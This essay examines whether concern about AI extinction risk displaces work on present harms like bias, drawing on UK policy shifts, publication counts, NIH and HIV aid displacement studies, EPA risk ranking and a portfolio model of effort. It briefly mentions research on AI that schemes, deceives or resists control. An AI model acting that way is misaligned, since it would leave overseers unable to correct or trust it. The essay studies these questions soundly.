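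Two governments dropped the vocabulary of both camps within a few months. If one camp had taken resources from the other, one vocabulary should have survived. The pattern suggests that a political change hurt both camps.

Kyle gave two other reasons. He hoped the change would encourage economic growth, and the government announced an agreement with Anthropic on the same day. He also wrote in a letter to a parliamentary committee that other parts of his department were dealing with bias, through a competition for technical solutions to discrimination and work on checking that AI is safe to adopt (Kyle, 2025). Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which does independent research on AI, said it was unclear whether anyone still had a plan for these harms.

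These explanations could all be partly true, but each should have left different evidence. If the work on bias only moved, the department's spending on it elsewhere should have risen by about as much as the institute's fell. If the change was planned before the American election of November 2024, that would count against Trump's influence. If the new crime team took over posts and money that had gone to research on bias, then bias lost out to the risk of misuse by criminals, not to extinction risk.

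Research on loss of control continued. Meyer reported that the AI Security Institute no longer seemed to be focusing on it, but ten days after the announcement Kyle wrote that the country must not ignore risks from the models themselves. The institute, which now has £66 million a year, lists alignment, control and autonomy among its research areas. It also lists AI's influence on people's views and the resilience of society, so it hasn't abandoned social harms altogether, though bias is not among its examples.

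The extinction warnings may still have made the decision to leave bias out easier to defend. The government's stated reason was that the institute would study "the most serious risks", and people worried about extinction had spent years encouraging officials to think in those terms. A minister who wanted to drop bias for political reasons would have found that ranking convenient. But if the ranking alone were enough, the institutes in other countries should have narrowed their work too. Rachovitsa reports that their international network rejected a suggestion from the United States and Britain to change its name, and that the head of South Korea's institute said safety risks "don't suddenly disappear". This suggests that politics in the United States and Britain mattered more than the ranking.

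### Losing the race as the real danger

At the Paris summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance said that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety" (Axios, 2025). He also said that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which had been the title of the conference "a couple of years ago".

People who talk about winning at AI treat it as a race, in which the problem is falling behind a rival, the cause is caution and the remedy is speed. The fear of losing this race competes with worries about other AI risks differently from how those worries compete with one another. Someone worried about extinction and someone worried about discrimination may both want independent tests of AI models. Someone who mainly fears losing the race sees almost any test that delays a product as a drawback, so this fear can displace both of the other worries.

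In Paris, the United States and Britain refused to sign a joint declaration that referred to international governance, inclusive AI and unequal access to digital technology. The United States objected to excessive regulation, but Meyer notes that many people thought a government opposed to diversity programmes would never have signed a text about inclusion. Britain cited national security and concerns about "global governance". The refusals were an immediate setback for supporters of both safety and fairness.

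It is less clear that fear of losing the race caused the refusals. Trump had already rescinded Biden's order, and he might have rejected the declaration whatever China was doing. The French hosts had also called their meeting an "AI Action Summit", so the move away from safety began before Vance spoke. A government that only feared falling behind should accept safeguards that bind its rival equally, since they wouldn't change who was ahead. A government that refused them would probably have other reasons for opposing regulation. Such common rules may have been possible, since China was one of the 29 states that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, a political commitment to cooperate on AI safety.

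### Do safety and ethics researchers compete?

If AI risks compete for researchers' time, the competition might show in what researchers publish. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences by their titles and abstracts. Ethics papers were about harm that AI does to people and groups, such as discrimination or loss of privacy, while safety papers were about highly capable systems and dangers such as misuse and loss of control.

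| | 2020 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted papers | 6,946 | 20,160 |
| Ethics papers | 318 | 1,213 |
| Safety papers | 34 | 1,282 |

Safety overtook ethics in 2025, and Silva argues that safety has overshadowed ethics. But the number of ethics papers nearly quadrupled while the conferences roughly tripled in size, so ethics rose from about 4.6% to 6.0% of all papers. Safety's extra share came from other AI research. Paper counts can't rule out that ethics would have grown even faster without safety, since the spread of chatbots gave ethicists plenty to study too.

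The date when safety research overtook ethics research also depends on definitions. Silva counted research on robustness (a model's reliability under unusual conditions) as neither safety nor ethics. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, counted it as safety and found almost equal numbers of safety and ethics papers over the whole period since 2020.

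Very little of the new safety research is about the dangers that dominate the public argument. In Silva's count, only 28 of 2,182 safety papers were about controlling AI systems that might resist, AI that schemes or deceives, tests for dangerous capabilities, or biological weapons. Almost three-quarters were about how models work internally, how to attack them or how to train them to behave as intended. Much of that work could also help prevent fraud or abusive chatbots. If safety research has drawn people away from ethics, little of that shift is due to research specifically on extinction.

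Silva's more serious complaint is about whose harm counts as a safety problem. Only 11% of the safety papers mentioned harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. Eight safety papers mentioned race, and none named Black communities. Some researchers had found that filters against toxic language, a safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English, but they published this as ethics research. Silva's rules for sorting papers put most research on social bias under ethics, which partly explains the split. So Silva also checked the wording of the 254 papers that focused on race, whatever their category, and only three described racial harm in the language of safety.

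This is a good criticism of safety research, but it is evidence of exclusion rather than displacement. If safety researchers had once studied harm to people and then moved to other subjects, the share of their papers that mentioned such harm would have fallen. Instead, it rose slightly, from 10.6% in 2020–22 to 11.3% in 2023–25.

Roytburg and Miller mapped who had worked together on 6,442 safety and ethics papers from 12 conferences. About 83% of the collaborations were between people in the same field. Only 16.9% of the possible pairs of a safety author and an ethics author were within five steps of each other through shared co-authors, compared with the 21.5% expected if the labels "safety" and "ethics" had been assigned at random.

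The most productive 1% of authors lay on 58% of the shortest chains connecting the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that the connection is fragile. But the figure was 53% when labels were random, so it mostly reflects that a few people in any field write a great many papers. Although the two fields are mostly separate, 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both.

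The separation between AI safety and AI ethics research does not show that they compete for researchers, and it may make competition less likely. A safety laboratory that hires an engineer who would never have studied discrimination does not reduce the number of ethics researchers. If researchers who work in both fields wrote fewer ethics papers after receiving safety grants, and similar researchers without such grants did not, that would be good evidence that safety money draws researchers away from ethics.

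The public quarrel is also rare in research papers. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026) used a language model to rate how far 3,536 AI safety and ethics papers engaged with the other field and how far they combined the two. About 95% did little of either. Only 32 papers attacked the other side outright, and ethics papers were about four times as likely to do so as safety papers. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think this mutual neglect does harm too. Both fields study how to explain a model's decisions, fix misleading benchmarks and make systems respect human values, so each may waste time rediscovering what the other already knows.

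### Laws and election campaigns

A legislature has to divide its time among many more subjects than an AI conference does. Silva cites two American state laws from 2025 as signs that politics has moved towards catastrophic risk. In September, Governor Newsom of California signed a law that requires developers of the most advanced models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, a year after he vetoed a bill on that subject. Governor Hochul of New York then signed a law that also requires safety frameworks from developers of such models.

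Neither law shows that lawmakers set aside present harms to pass it. Two weeks after signing the first, Newsom signed another on companion chatbots, which includes protections for children and for users at risk of suicide. California's legislature sends its governor hundreds of bills a year, so one AI bill seldom keeps another from passing.

Colorado's delay of its AI discrimination law is weak evidence for the distraction argument. The state passed the broad law in 2024 and postponed it in August 2025, a month before Newsom signed California's law on catastrophic risk. But a different legislature made that decision, under pressure from businesses and officials who thought the law would be too costly to follow. Stronger evidence of displacement would be a sponsor who abandoned a discrimination bill to work on a catastrophe bill, or a committee that spent so long on a catastrophe bill that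 it ran out of time for a discrimination bill.

Competition may also begin after a law passes. An agency that must enforce two new laws with the same staff may neglect one. Laws that require safety frameworks could have a similar effect inside companies. Silva notes that these frameworks mostly set limits for weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, and that few require a company to act when a model treats racial groups differently. NVIDIA and Cohere are exceptions. Companies may still test for discrimination under other policies, so it would be more useful to compare how many people did that work before and after the frameworks became compulsory.

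Candidates in the November 2026 midterm elections had less room than lawmakers to address several AI risks, because a 30-second advertisement can cover only one or two. They had good reason to choose jobs and children, which had done well in message tests. This suggests that jobs were more likely to push extinction out of an advertisement than extinction was to push out jobs. Comparing each candidate's advertisements from before and after Coxon's resignation could show whether September's warnings changed this. A candidate who stopped talking about jobs in order to talk about superintelligence would be much better evidence of displacement than two candidates who had always chosen different subjects.

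## What have health and environmental agencies learned from ranking risks?

Health agencies had been choosing between dangers for decades before anyone asked a government to rank the risks of AI, and they had much better data, since they know roughly how many people each disease kills or disables. Even so, their spending has followed those numbers only loosely, and many experts came to think that a ranking of diseases was not what the agencies needed. American environmental regulators had a similar experience with far worse data, so theirs is the closer parallel for AI.

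### Counting lost years of health

The burden of a disease is the total harm it does to a population. Counting deaths is the simplest way to measure it, but this leaves out diseases that disable people without killing them and treats a death at 90 like a death at 9. Epidemiologists therefore use the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is one lost year of healthy life.

To calculate a disease's DALYs, researchers multiply the years people live with the disease by a weight between 0 (full health) and 1 (as bad as death), then add the years people lose by dying early. A woman who dies of a disease at 60 but would otherwise have lived to 85 adds 25 DALYs. A man who lives for ten years with a disease weighted 0.2 adds two.

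Which disease ranks first can depend on the measure. *NIH Disease Funding Levels and Burden of Disease* (Gillum, Gouveia and colleagues, 2011) compared 29 conditions in North America. Heart disease caused the most deaths, depression the most disability-adjusted life years (DALYs), and dental disorders the most new cases, so a campaigner for any of the three could truthfully call it the biggest problem on the list.

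### Does research money follow the burden?

Gillum and colleagues examined whether the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of medical research in the United States, spends most on the diseases that do the most harm. They compared its 2006 spending on each disease with that disease's burden in 2004, measured in disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). The last column here divides the spending by the DALYs.

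| Condition | Deaths | DALYs | NIH research money | Money per DALY |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDS | 14,000 | 583,000 | $2,902 million | about $5,000 |
| Breast cancer | 53,000 | 684,000 | $718 million | about $1,050 |
| Heart disease | 531,000 | 3,048,000 | $398 million | about $130 |
| Depression | 1,000 | 4,564,000 | $335 million | about $73 |
| Chronic obstructive lung disease | 132,000 | 1,647,000 | $67 million | about $41 |

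Across all 29 conditions, DALYs accounted for 33% of the variation in funding, compared with 39% in figures from 1996. The match had not improved, although in the intervening years the Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, had reviewed the NIH's priority-setting at the request of Congress and recommended giving more weight to disease burden.

Carter and Gevorkian (2024), in *The persistence of very low correlations between NIH research funding and disease*, found an even weaker link between funding and burden from 1994 to 2019. They left HIV out of their main analysis because its unusually high funding distorted the results, but DALYs still accounted for only about 13% of the variation in funding in an average year. Their method probably explains part of the difference. Gillum and colleagues used logarithms, which stop a few extreme diseases from dominating the result, and Carter and Gevorkian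 did not. Other studies, listed in *Assessment of Prevention Research Measuring Leading Risk Factors and Causes of Mortality*, did find that the NIH spends more on diseases with a larger burden. So burden has some influence on funding, but much less than an outsider might expect.

A mismatch between funding and disease burden need not be a mistake. AIDS is a smaller burden in the United States than it once was partly because research produced drugs that keep patients alive, so the funding may look excessive only because it worked. HIV research also led to treatments for hepatitis C. A mismatch may also arise because a severe disease offers scientists no promising leads, while a milder one is close to a cure. Brookings (2023) describes a rough division of labour in which Congress judges health need when it funds the separate institutes, and scientists judge opportunity when they review individual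 projects. It concludes that "we have no way to tell" whether the balance between the two is right.

Some changes in funding had little to do with need or opportunity. From 2016, politicians increased spending on Alzheimer's disease by about 5% of the NIH budget, although its share of the disease burden had not changed. Carter and Gevorkian report that the sudden increase overloaded the agency's staff, and that some researchers added references to Alzheimer's to applications barely related to the disease.

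### Did money for HIV displace other health aid?

HIV is the best-studied case of one danger gaining money while people working on others feared for their funding. From the late 1990s, rich countries sharply increased their aid for HIV programmes in poorer ones. Supporters of "AIDS exceptionalism" held that the epidemic needed a response unlike that to any other disease. Critics answered that this response left other health programmes short of money. *The history of AIDS exceptionalism* cites one critic, Roger England, who argued that aid for HIV was out of proportion to its share of the world's disease. In Rwanda, for example, where 3% of people had HIV, donors gave $47 million for HIV and $18 million for malaria, the leading cause of illness and death. According to *‘Show me the money’*, a study of American health aid, a Rwandan government report called this "a gross misallocation of resources".

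But disproportionate funding for HIV programmes takes money from malaria programmes only if the malaria programmes would otherwise have received more. Three researchers or teams looked for such a loss in different places.

In 2008 the political scientist Jeremy Shiffman added up what donors had committed to health in poorer countries, using records that governments send to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. According to a summary by the Center for Global Development, a Washington think tank, the share for AIDS grew from about 5% in 1992–93 to about 30% in 2003–05. Total health aid quadrupled over the same period, from $2.7 billion to $11.1 billion, so aid for everything except AIDS still rose from roughly $2.6 billion to $7.8 billion. Among the other categories, only family planning shrank in real terms.

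This is good evidence that HIV did not take up all the money for health. It can't show whether the other categories would have grown faster without HIV, and the records are unreliable. *How HIV/AIDS scale-up has impacted on non-HIV priority services in Zambia* puts HIV's share of health aid in 2007 at either 23% or 47%, depending on the source.

Lordan, Tang and Carmignani (2011), in *Has HIV/AIDS displaced other health funding priorities?*, used a newer dataset of what donors actually paid out between 1991 and 2007 to 44 countries, all of which had malaria, tuberculosis, HIV and weak health services. They tested whether a country's aid for other health purposes fell in the same year or the next when its HIV aid rose, after allowing for national income, worldwide trends and lasting differences between countries. They measured any loss in dollars because a programme's share of aid can fall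 while its funding grows.

Lordan and colleagues found that HIV aid displaced other health aid in two areas. A 1% rise in a country's HIV aid went with a fall of about 0.09% in aid for its general health services. Aid for malaria fell much more, an effect they call "large and worrying" in the published article. Aid for tuberculosis did not fall, perhaps because HIV makes people more likely to fall ill with tuberculosis, so donors deal with the two together. In countries where no more than 1% of adults had HIV, they found no displacement.

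The direction of the malaria result may be right, but its size is hard to believe. An earlier version of the article estimated that malaria aid fell 11% for each 1% rise in HIV aid the year before. At that rate, a 10% rise in HIV aid would by itself remove nearly two-thirds of a country's malaria aid, and HIV aid often grew by far more than 10% a year. The finding can still fit with Shiffman's totals, because malaria aid could grow worldwide but more slowly in the countries where HIV aid was rising fastest.

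In *HIV Donor Funding Has Both Boosted and Curbed the Delivery...*, Karen Grépin (2012) studied how HIV aid affected the other services that clinics in sub-Saharan Africa delivered from 2003 to 2010. In some countries the aid reduced childhood immunisation, especially where health workers were fewest relative to the population. It may also have improved some care for pregnant women, such as blood tests, which fit well with HIV programmes because both need the same blood samples.

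Grépin's result helps explain the others. Donors can double a budget in a year, but nobody can double the number of nurses that fast. When HIV programmes had money for staff, some of the nurses they hired would presumably have been vaccinating children otherwise. The services that gained were those a nurse could provide in the same visit as HIV care. Neither effect would have shown up in the aid spending alone.

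### How patients' campaigns changed the ranking

Much of the pressure on health budgets comes from patients and their families. In *Disease Politics and Medical Research Funding* (2012), the sociologist Rachel Kahn Best tracked federal research money for 53 diseases over 19 years and found that diseases with organised advocates got more. Gillum and colleagues similarly found that a disease's charity income helped to predict its NIH funding, even after they allowed for disability-adjusted life years (DALYs).

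Best also found that the campaigns changed how officials judged every disease. Policymakers had mostly thought of research money as support for scientists, but the campaigners persuaded them to think of it as a benefit to patients. It then became natural to ask whether each group of patients was getting its fair share, and politicians started to compare diseases by "dollars per death". The measure was therefore partly a product of lobbying. It favors heart disease over depression, which kills few people directly.

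Thinking about patients also led people to ask who deserved help. The Society Pages, a sociology website, gives the example of lung and liver cancer, which many people blame on patients' smoking or drinking. Diseases with this stigma generally received less research money.

Disease campaigns rarely took money from one another, according to "Budget Battles", a chapter of Best's *Common Enemies* (2019). They succeeded most when the whole NIH budget was growing. The book also argues that single-disease campaigns enlarged the total. In the 1950s, 77% of urban Americans had given money to fight tuberculosis and 70% to fight polio, and Best thinks this taught millions of people to be donors who later gave to other causes. On this view, without the breast cancer campaign, the NIH would have had less money overall rather than more to spend on hepatitis.

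An article in Bioethics Today describes the same history differently, as a slide from a common effort to enlarge the research budget into a contest in which one disease's gain is another's loss. Best's claim about what donors would have done without the pink-ribbon campaign is an inference, because nobody can observe what would have happened. But the two accounts may describe different years, since a contest that is harmless while the budget grows by 10% a year can turn nasty when the budget stops growing.

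But Best also found that when medical research competed with other federal spending, it tended to win out over programmes that moved money to poorer people. Research on one disease may not have taken money from research on another, while disease research as a whole took money from other programmes. Checking only whether work on extinction and work on discrimination take money from each other could miss a similar loss, for example if both took it from research on the safety of ordinary software.

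### Ranking remedies instead of diseases

Researchers who find that spending doesn't match disease burden often assume that it should. One team criticised the World Health Organization for spending 87% of its budget on infectious diseases, which caused less than 15% of the world's deaths and DALYs. A 2026 paper, *On the Unfairness of the ‘Fair-share Principle’ for Health Research*, calls this assumption the "fair-share principle" and argues against it.

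A small example shows what is wrong with the principle, at least for money spent on treatment and prevention:

- Disease A costs a population 1,000 DALYs, and it costs $500 to avert each one.
- Disease B costs 100 DALYs, and it costs $50 to avert each one.

A's burden is ten times B's, but an official with $5,000 can avert only 10 DALYs by spending it on A, compared with all 100 of B's by spending it on B. Dividing the money in proportion to burden gives A about $4,545 and B about $455, which averts roughly 18 DALYs. That is fairer to people with A than giving A nothing, but it leaves most of the preventable illness in place. If the official spends the first $5,000 on B and later receives another $5,000, the new money should go to A, because B's burden has been eliminated.

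From the 1990s many health economists ranked remedies by their cost per DALY averted. The World Bank's *World Development Report 1993* helped to spread the method. The burden figures were still useful, because without them nobody would know how many DALYs a remedy could avert before it ran out of patients. (How to divide money when costs rise along the way, or when nobody knows them, is a harder problem.)

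The method works for vaccines, whose cost and effect researchers can measure, but much less well for research, because nobody knows in advance what a laboratory will discover. It can also produce rankings that most people reject. In 1990, Oregon officials drafted a list of treatments for the state's public insurance scheme for poor people, ranked largely by cost-effectiveness. Dental caps came out just above surgery for ectopic pregnancy, a condition that can kill. After an outcry, the officials changed their method. David Hadorn, a physician who analysed the episode in 1991, thought cost-effectiveness had conflicted with people's powerful urge to rescue someone whose life is in danger.

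Arithmetic can't resolve that conflict. In the example, B's 100 DALYs might come from sparing 1,000 people a year of an illness that takes away a tenth of their health. A's 10 DALYs might come from extending one person's life by ten years. Some people would choose to help the 1,000, and others the one.

### What if people can't agree on priorities?

The philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin began with this kind of disagreement. They were writing in the 1990s, when American health insurers were refusing to pay for some treatments and patients wanted to know what gave the insurers the right. Daniels and Sabin thought that reasonable people would go on disagreeing about how much extra weight the sickest deserve, or when many small benefits outweigh one large one. If no principle settles the matter, they argued, people can still agree on a fair way to decide. They called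 their proposal "accountability for reasonableness", and it sets four conditions:

- Publicity: the people who decide publish their decisions and the reasons for them.
- Relevance: the reasons are ones that fair-minded people could accept as relevant to meeting needs with limited money.
- Revision and appeal: anyone affected can challenge a decision, and new evidence or arguments can change it.
- Enforcement: somebody makes sure that the first three conditions hold.

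Under these conditions, an insurer that turned down a treatment because its patients were unpopular could not publish that reason, and a minister could not defend a budget by saying that one group of patients had better lobbyists. Over time, published decisions come to work something like case law, so a committee that funds one costly drug has to explain why it refuses a similar one.

Critics reply that a committee could meet all the conditions and still choose badly, and that a lot depends on who counts as fair-minded. Wealthy patient groups are also likely to make better use of appeals than poor ones. These are real weaknesses, but Daniels and Sabin's aim was to give the people who lose some reason to accept the result, other than that somebody more powerful imposed it, rather than to find the correct ranking.

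### The EPA ranks 31 problems

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had no equivalent of the DALY when it tried to rank its problems. About nine major laws together set more goals than it could meet. In 1986 its head, Lee Thomas, asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare the risks these problems posed, and after about nine months they produced *Unfinished Business* (1987).

*Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (Morgenstern, 1987) describes how experts ranked the problems the agency deals with. Richard Morgenstern ran the agency's policy analysis office. The experts divided the agency's field into 31 problems, such as pesticide residues on food and abandoned waste sites. Four groups then ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, damage to nature, and damage to things like buildings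 and visibility. The experts did not try to combine the four rankings.

The experts had less data than they had hoped for. On toxic air pollution, they had reasonable information about roughly 30 chemicals, which together posed a moderately high risk to health, and almost none about hundreds or thousands of others that might also be dangerous. The group had to guess whether the 30 made up only a small part of the total risk or were the most dangerous ones, since the agency had probably studied the most worrying chemicals first. Morgenstern calls the whole project expert opinion rather than objective analysis, though the participants ended up confident that the differences they had found were real.

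No problem ranked high on all four lists or low on all four. The experts' views also differed a good deal from the public's. Frederick Allen, who took part, compared the two in EPA Journal's *Environmental Risk* (1987), using opinion polls from 1984 to 1986.

| Problem | EPA experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous waste sites | Medium or low | High |
| Accidents at chemical plants | Medium or low | High |
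| Outdoor air pollution | High | High |
| Pesticide residues on food | High | Medium |
| Indoor air pollution | High for health, low for nature | Low |
| Global warming | High for nature, low for health | Low |

The agency's spending was closer to the public's ranking of risks than to its own experts' ranking. It put a great deal of effort into waste sites and little into indoor air pollution and global warming.

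Allen thought that the public lacked information and overrated dramatic dangers, but also that the public and the experts had answered different questions. The experts counted harm across the whole country, and few Americans lived close enough to a waste site for it to hurt them. The public seemed to know this. In the polls, 76% called chemical waste a most serious problem, yet only 16% thought there was any near enough to threaten their own health. People also cared about things the experts had deliberately left out, such as whether those at risk had chosen to run it and whether somebody was to blame. If a factory secretly poisons a town's well, a count of the resulting cancer cases leaves out the factory's wrongdoing.

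The experts' rankings weren't perfect either. They ranked global warming low as a risk to human health, which few scientists would do today. But they ranked it far higher overall than the public did, which looks very good in hindsight.

Morgenstern was careful about how the agency could use the list. The experts had ranked the risk that remained under existing controls, so a problem might rank low because the agency was already working hard on it. River pollution from factories was probably one such problem, and spending less on it could have brought the risk back. The experts had also ignored the cost of reducing each risk, partly to keep the project manageable and partly because a list that led straight to budget cuts would have alarmed the people compiling it. Morgenstern still suspected that money would do more good on neglected high risks, because the first steps against a problem tend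 to be the cheapest, but he admitted that nobody had done the analysis.

### Objections to putting the worst things first

Thomas's successor, William Reilly, asked the agency's outside scientific advisers to review the exercise. Their report, EPA's *Reducing Risk* (1990), praised it, but its first recommendation was to target "opportunities for the greatest risk reduction", not simply the greatest risks. The advisers had reached much the same idea as the health economists. Where the law allowed a choice, they also wanted the agency to spend its budget on the most serious problems.

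That worried a lot of people, including some environmentalists. The researchers Adam Finkel and Dominic Golding collected the arguments in *Worst Things First?* (1994), which grew out of a conference. Several contributors thought that ranking problems was the wrong place to start:

- Mary O'Brien, a campaigning scientist, wanted officials to address problems instead of ranking them. An official who asks which of two poisons is worse may never ask whether anybody needs to use either.
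- The biologist Barry Commoner argued for preventing pollution at its source. In Commoner's view the great successes came from stopping the use of a substance, such as lead in petrol, and not from trimming the risk a little at a time.
- Robert Bullard, a sociologist, objected that national totals hide who bears the harm. A waste site that adds little to the country's cancer cases may be one of several in the same poor, mostly Black neighbourhood.
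- Nicholas Ashford, who studied technology policy, thought a ranking takes today's technology for granted, when regulators could push industry to invent something safer.

Supporters of ranking reasonably replied that an agency with a limited budget ranks its problems whether it means to or not. If it won't do so openly, the latest law and the loudest complaints will determine the ranking. *Reducing Risk* makes this case, warning that money spent on small problems leaves people exposed to larger ones.

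This reply partly answers O'Brien's objection, because finding alternatives also takes staff, and somebody must decide which problem gets them first. Bullard's objection is harder to answer. Agencies can meet it only by considering who is harmed when they rank risks, for example by asking how much harm falls on the worst-affected tenth of people, and the EPA's experts had not done that.

Ranking risks also raised a political worry. *Unfinished Business* was meant to show what the agency was neglecting, but others could read its list as a guide to which protections to drop. People who wanted every environmental rule to pass a cost-benefit test later used it to argue their case.

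### Which lessons carry over to AI?

The health economists drew the most useful lesson for AI, which is to rank remedies as well as dangers. A government can ask what inspectors, secure computers, research grants or a hotline for fraud victims are each likely to achieve and cost.

The EPA's decision not to combine its four lists is also worth copying. A panel that ranked AI risks separately by deaths, money lost, damage to rights and whether people could undo the harm would probably find, as the EPA did, that no risk tops every list. That result would show that people who call extinction the real risk and people who call discrimination the real risk may be judging risks by different criteria.

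A risk can also rank low because a precaution is working. If few people have used a chatbot to help make a biological weapon, the safeguards may be part of the reason. Removing them because the harm is rare would repeat the error Morgenstern warned about with river pollution.

If work on one AI risk harms work on another, the HIV studies suggest it is more likely to do so by hiring the people who can test a powerful model for dangerous behaviour than by taking funding. Money for AI safety can grow quickly, but the number of those people can't. The Alzheimer's episode suggests also watching for relabelled projects, since researchers have a strong incentive to describe their old work in terms of whichever AI danger their funders suddenly favour.

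The agencies' way of measuring harm does not carry over to every AI risk. Epidemiologists can estimate DALYs because millions of people fall ill and die every year, and doctors record it. Some AI harms could be counted in a similar way: banks could count losses to cloned voices, and coroners could record deaths that involved a chatbot. Extinction can't be measured this way because there will never be a series of cases to count.

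Suppose extinction were added to the table anyway. If eight billion people each have about 40 healthy years left, it would cause a loss of 320 billion DALYs. An estimated chance of one in 1,000 a year gives an expected burden of 320 million DALYs a year, more than 500 times the burden of AIDS in North America in 2004. An estimate of one in ten million gives 32,000, about a twentieth of the AIDS burden. Extinction would rank first or nearly last depending on a probability that nobody can measure, and the table would not show this.

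*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, in which 272 experts rated 24 risks, is therefore much closer to *Unfinished Business* than to a table of DALYs. It records careful judgement, and the iceberg problem is worse for AI. The EPA's experts knew little about thousands of chemicals, but those chemicals already existed, whereas many of the AI systems that people worry about most don't exist yet. Burden figures for AI would also go out of date faster. Gillum and colleagues could reasonably use two-year-old data on heart disease, but two-year-old data on AI would predate the Hugging Face incident. Unlike heart disease, some AI harms involve opponents who adapt, such as fraudsters who change their methods when a government spends more on fighting fraud.

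Relying only on measurable risks would also bias an agency's priorities. Morgenstern records a complaint that as the EPA got better at estimating cancer cases, it paid too little attention to damage to nature, which it couldn't quantify. An AI agency with excellent figures on fraud but none on the concentration of power could easily neglect the latter.

Agencies can compare ways of addressing a single risk more reliably than they can compare different risks. The EPA could already compare regulations by their cost per cancer case avoided, even though it couldn't weigh a cancer case against damage to a river. Similarly, a government could run a trial of two ways to stop voice-cloning fraud and keep the cheaper one that works. It could also measure which of two tests more often catches a model that researchers have deliberately trained to misbehave. Neither result would show how much of the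 budget should go to fraud and how much to loss of control.

That decision will rest on judgement for a long time, so the ideas of Daniels and Sabin may carry over better than anything else here, because their conditions can be met without measuring the burden of each risk. When Britain's AI Security Institute dropped bias, the government explained that the institute would study "the most serious risks". Accountability for reasonableness, their framework, would also have required the government to publish the comparison that ranked bias lower, give the people affected a way to dispute it, and say what evidence would make it reconsider.

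## When is it better to spread effort over several AI risks?

In the example of the two diseases, every DALY from the same disease cost the same to avert, but few remedies work that way. The first million dollars spent against voice-cloning fraud might pay for a hotline and training for every bank's staff, while the tenth million might go to pursuing the few criminals who got past those defenses. The marginal return falls as effort grows, and at some point the money would do more good elsewhere.

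A portfolio approach divides effort among several risks according to their marginal returns and how uncertain they are. This often works better than concentrating on one risk, but not always. People who fear extinction have a serious argument for concentrating on that risk.

### Two risks and 100 units of effort

A simple formula can represent falling returns. If people put effort x into a risk, the harm they avert is

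H(1 − e^(−x/k))

Here H is the expected harm at stake, e is about 2.718, and k sets how fast returns fall. Each extra unit of effort removes roughly 1/k of the remaining harm, which is about 2% when k = 50 and about 5% when k = 20. When k is small, early effort removes harm quickly and leaves less for later effort to remove.

The curve has long been used in search theory, which *On several properties of uniformly optimal search plans* (2022) traces to papers Koopman published from 1946. Each pass a plane makes over the same patch of sea adds less to its chance of finding a lost ship, because it is increasingly likely to be flying over water it has already checked. Dividing flying hours among patches of sea is mathematically the same problem as dividing effort among risks.

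Suppose risk A has H = 100 and k = 50, risk B has H = 60 and k = 20, and there are 100 units of effort.

| Effort on A | Effort on B | Harm averted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 59.6 |
| 100 | 0 | 86.5 |
| 50 | 50 | 118.3 |
| 66 | 34 | 122.3 |

Putting all the effort into the larger risk, A, is a poor plan here, because the last unit of effort on A averts about 0.27, while the first unit on B would avert about 3. Even an equal split does far better.

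The last row is the best possible split. To find it, we look for the point where the next unit averts as much on A as on B:

(100/50)e^(−x/50) = (60/20)e^(−(100−x)/20)

This gives x ≈ 66, where another unit averts about 0.54 on either risk. If the two returns differed, moving a unit to the risk with the higher return would avert more harm.

The first eight units of spending should all go to B, the smaller risk, because a unit initially averts 3 on B and only 2 on A. After eight units, B's return has fallen to 2, and both risks should get a share of any further spending. A donor with five units who found neither risk funded should therefore give them all to B. *How much Diversity of AGI-Risk Organizations is Optimal?* (Peter, 2015) calls giving to a single charity a good presumption to start with. This is compatible with a portfolio approach, because a small donor hardly changes the returns,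 and the spreading happens across all donors together.

The example also assumes that people spend all 100 units. If we measure both effort and harm in dollars, they should stop when another dollar would avert less than a dollar of harm, which happens in this example after about 57 units. The economists Gordon and Loeb showed in 2002 that, under broad assumptions, the best spending on information security never exceeds about 37% of the expected loss. The formula above stays within this limit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the limit to controls on AI agents and warns that elaborate reviews of low-stakes actions put money in the wrong place.

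### When should one risk get everything?

Now let A's harm grow while everything else stays the same. All the effort should go to A once its hundredth unit averts more than B's first, which means

(H/50)e^(−2) > 3

or H above about 1,108. That is roughly 18 times the harm at stake in B.

Suppose B is expected to kill a million people. The threshold for putting extinction first is then an expected toll of about 18.5 million from A, which corresponds to a 0.23% probability of extinction. Hinton's and Hubinger's estimates are more than 40 times as high. If the two values of k are about right, someone who accepts either estimate should spend nothing on B. At Price's crude limit of one in ten million, they should instead put all their effort into B.

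The threshold rises steeply with the budget, to about 8,190 for 200 units of effort, because the last units add little once most of the possible work on A is done. A whole society therefore has more reason to spread its effort than a single foundation does. The threshold also depends on whether anyone knows how to reduce A. If k were 5,000 instead of 50, so that each unit removed only 0.02% of the danger, H would have to be about 15,300 to justify spending the whole budget on A. So a person can think extinction is by far the largest risk and still favour a mixed budget, because they believe nobody yet has a good way to spend the money on it.

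Several economists think the total budget is the bigger problem. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) reasons that because American policymakers value a life at roughly $10 million, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 a person, more than a year's GDP per head. That could justify spending 5% of GDP a year for 20 years, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the paper's scenarios, spending at least 1% is justified even if future generations count for nothing. Shulman and Thornley likewise argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that ordinary cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes.

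*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models a benevolent planner who would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid AI catastrophe, even with estimates from the bottom of the expert range. Actual spending on safety is close to zero. But the 10% figure assumes that the spending would be certain to prevent the disaster, which no research programme can guarantee. If these economists are even roughly right, the extra money for preventing extinction doesn't have to come from work on fraud or discrimination, since those budgets are tiny beside 1% of GDP.

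### When half an effort achieves nothing

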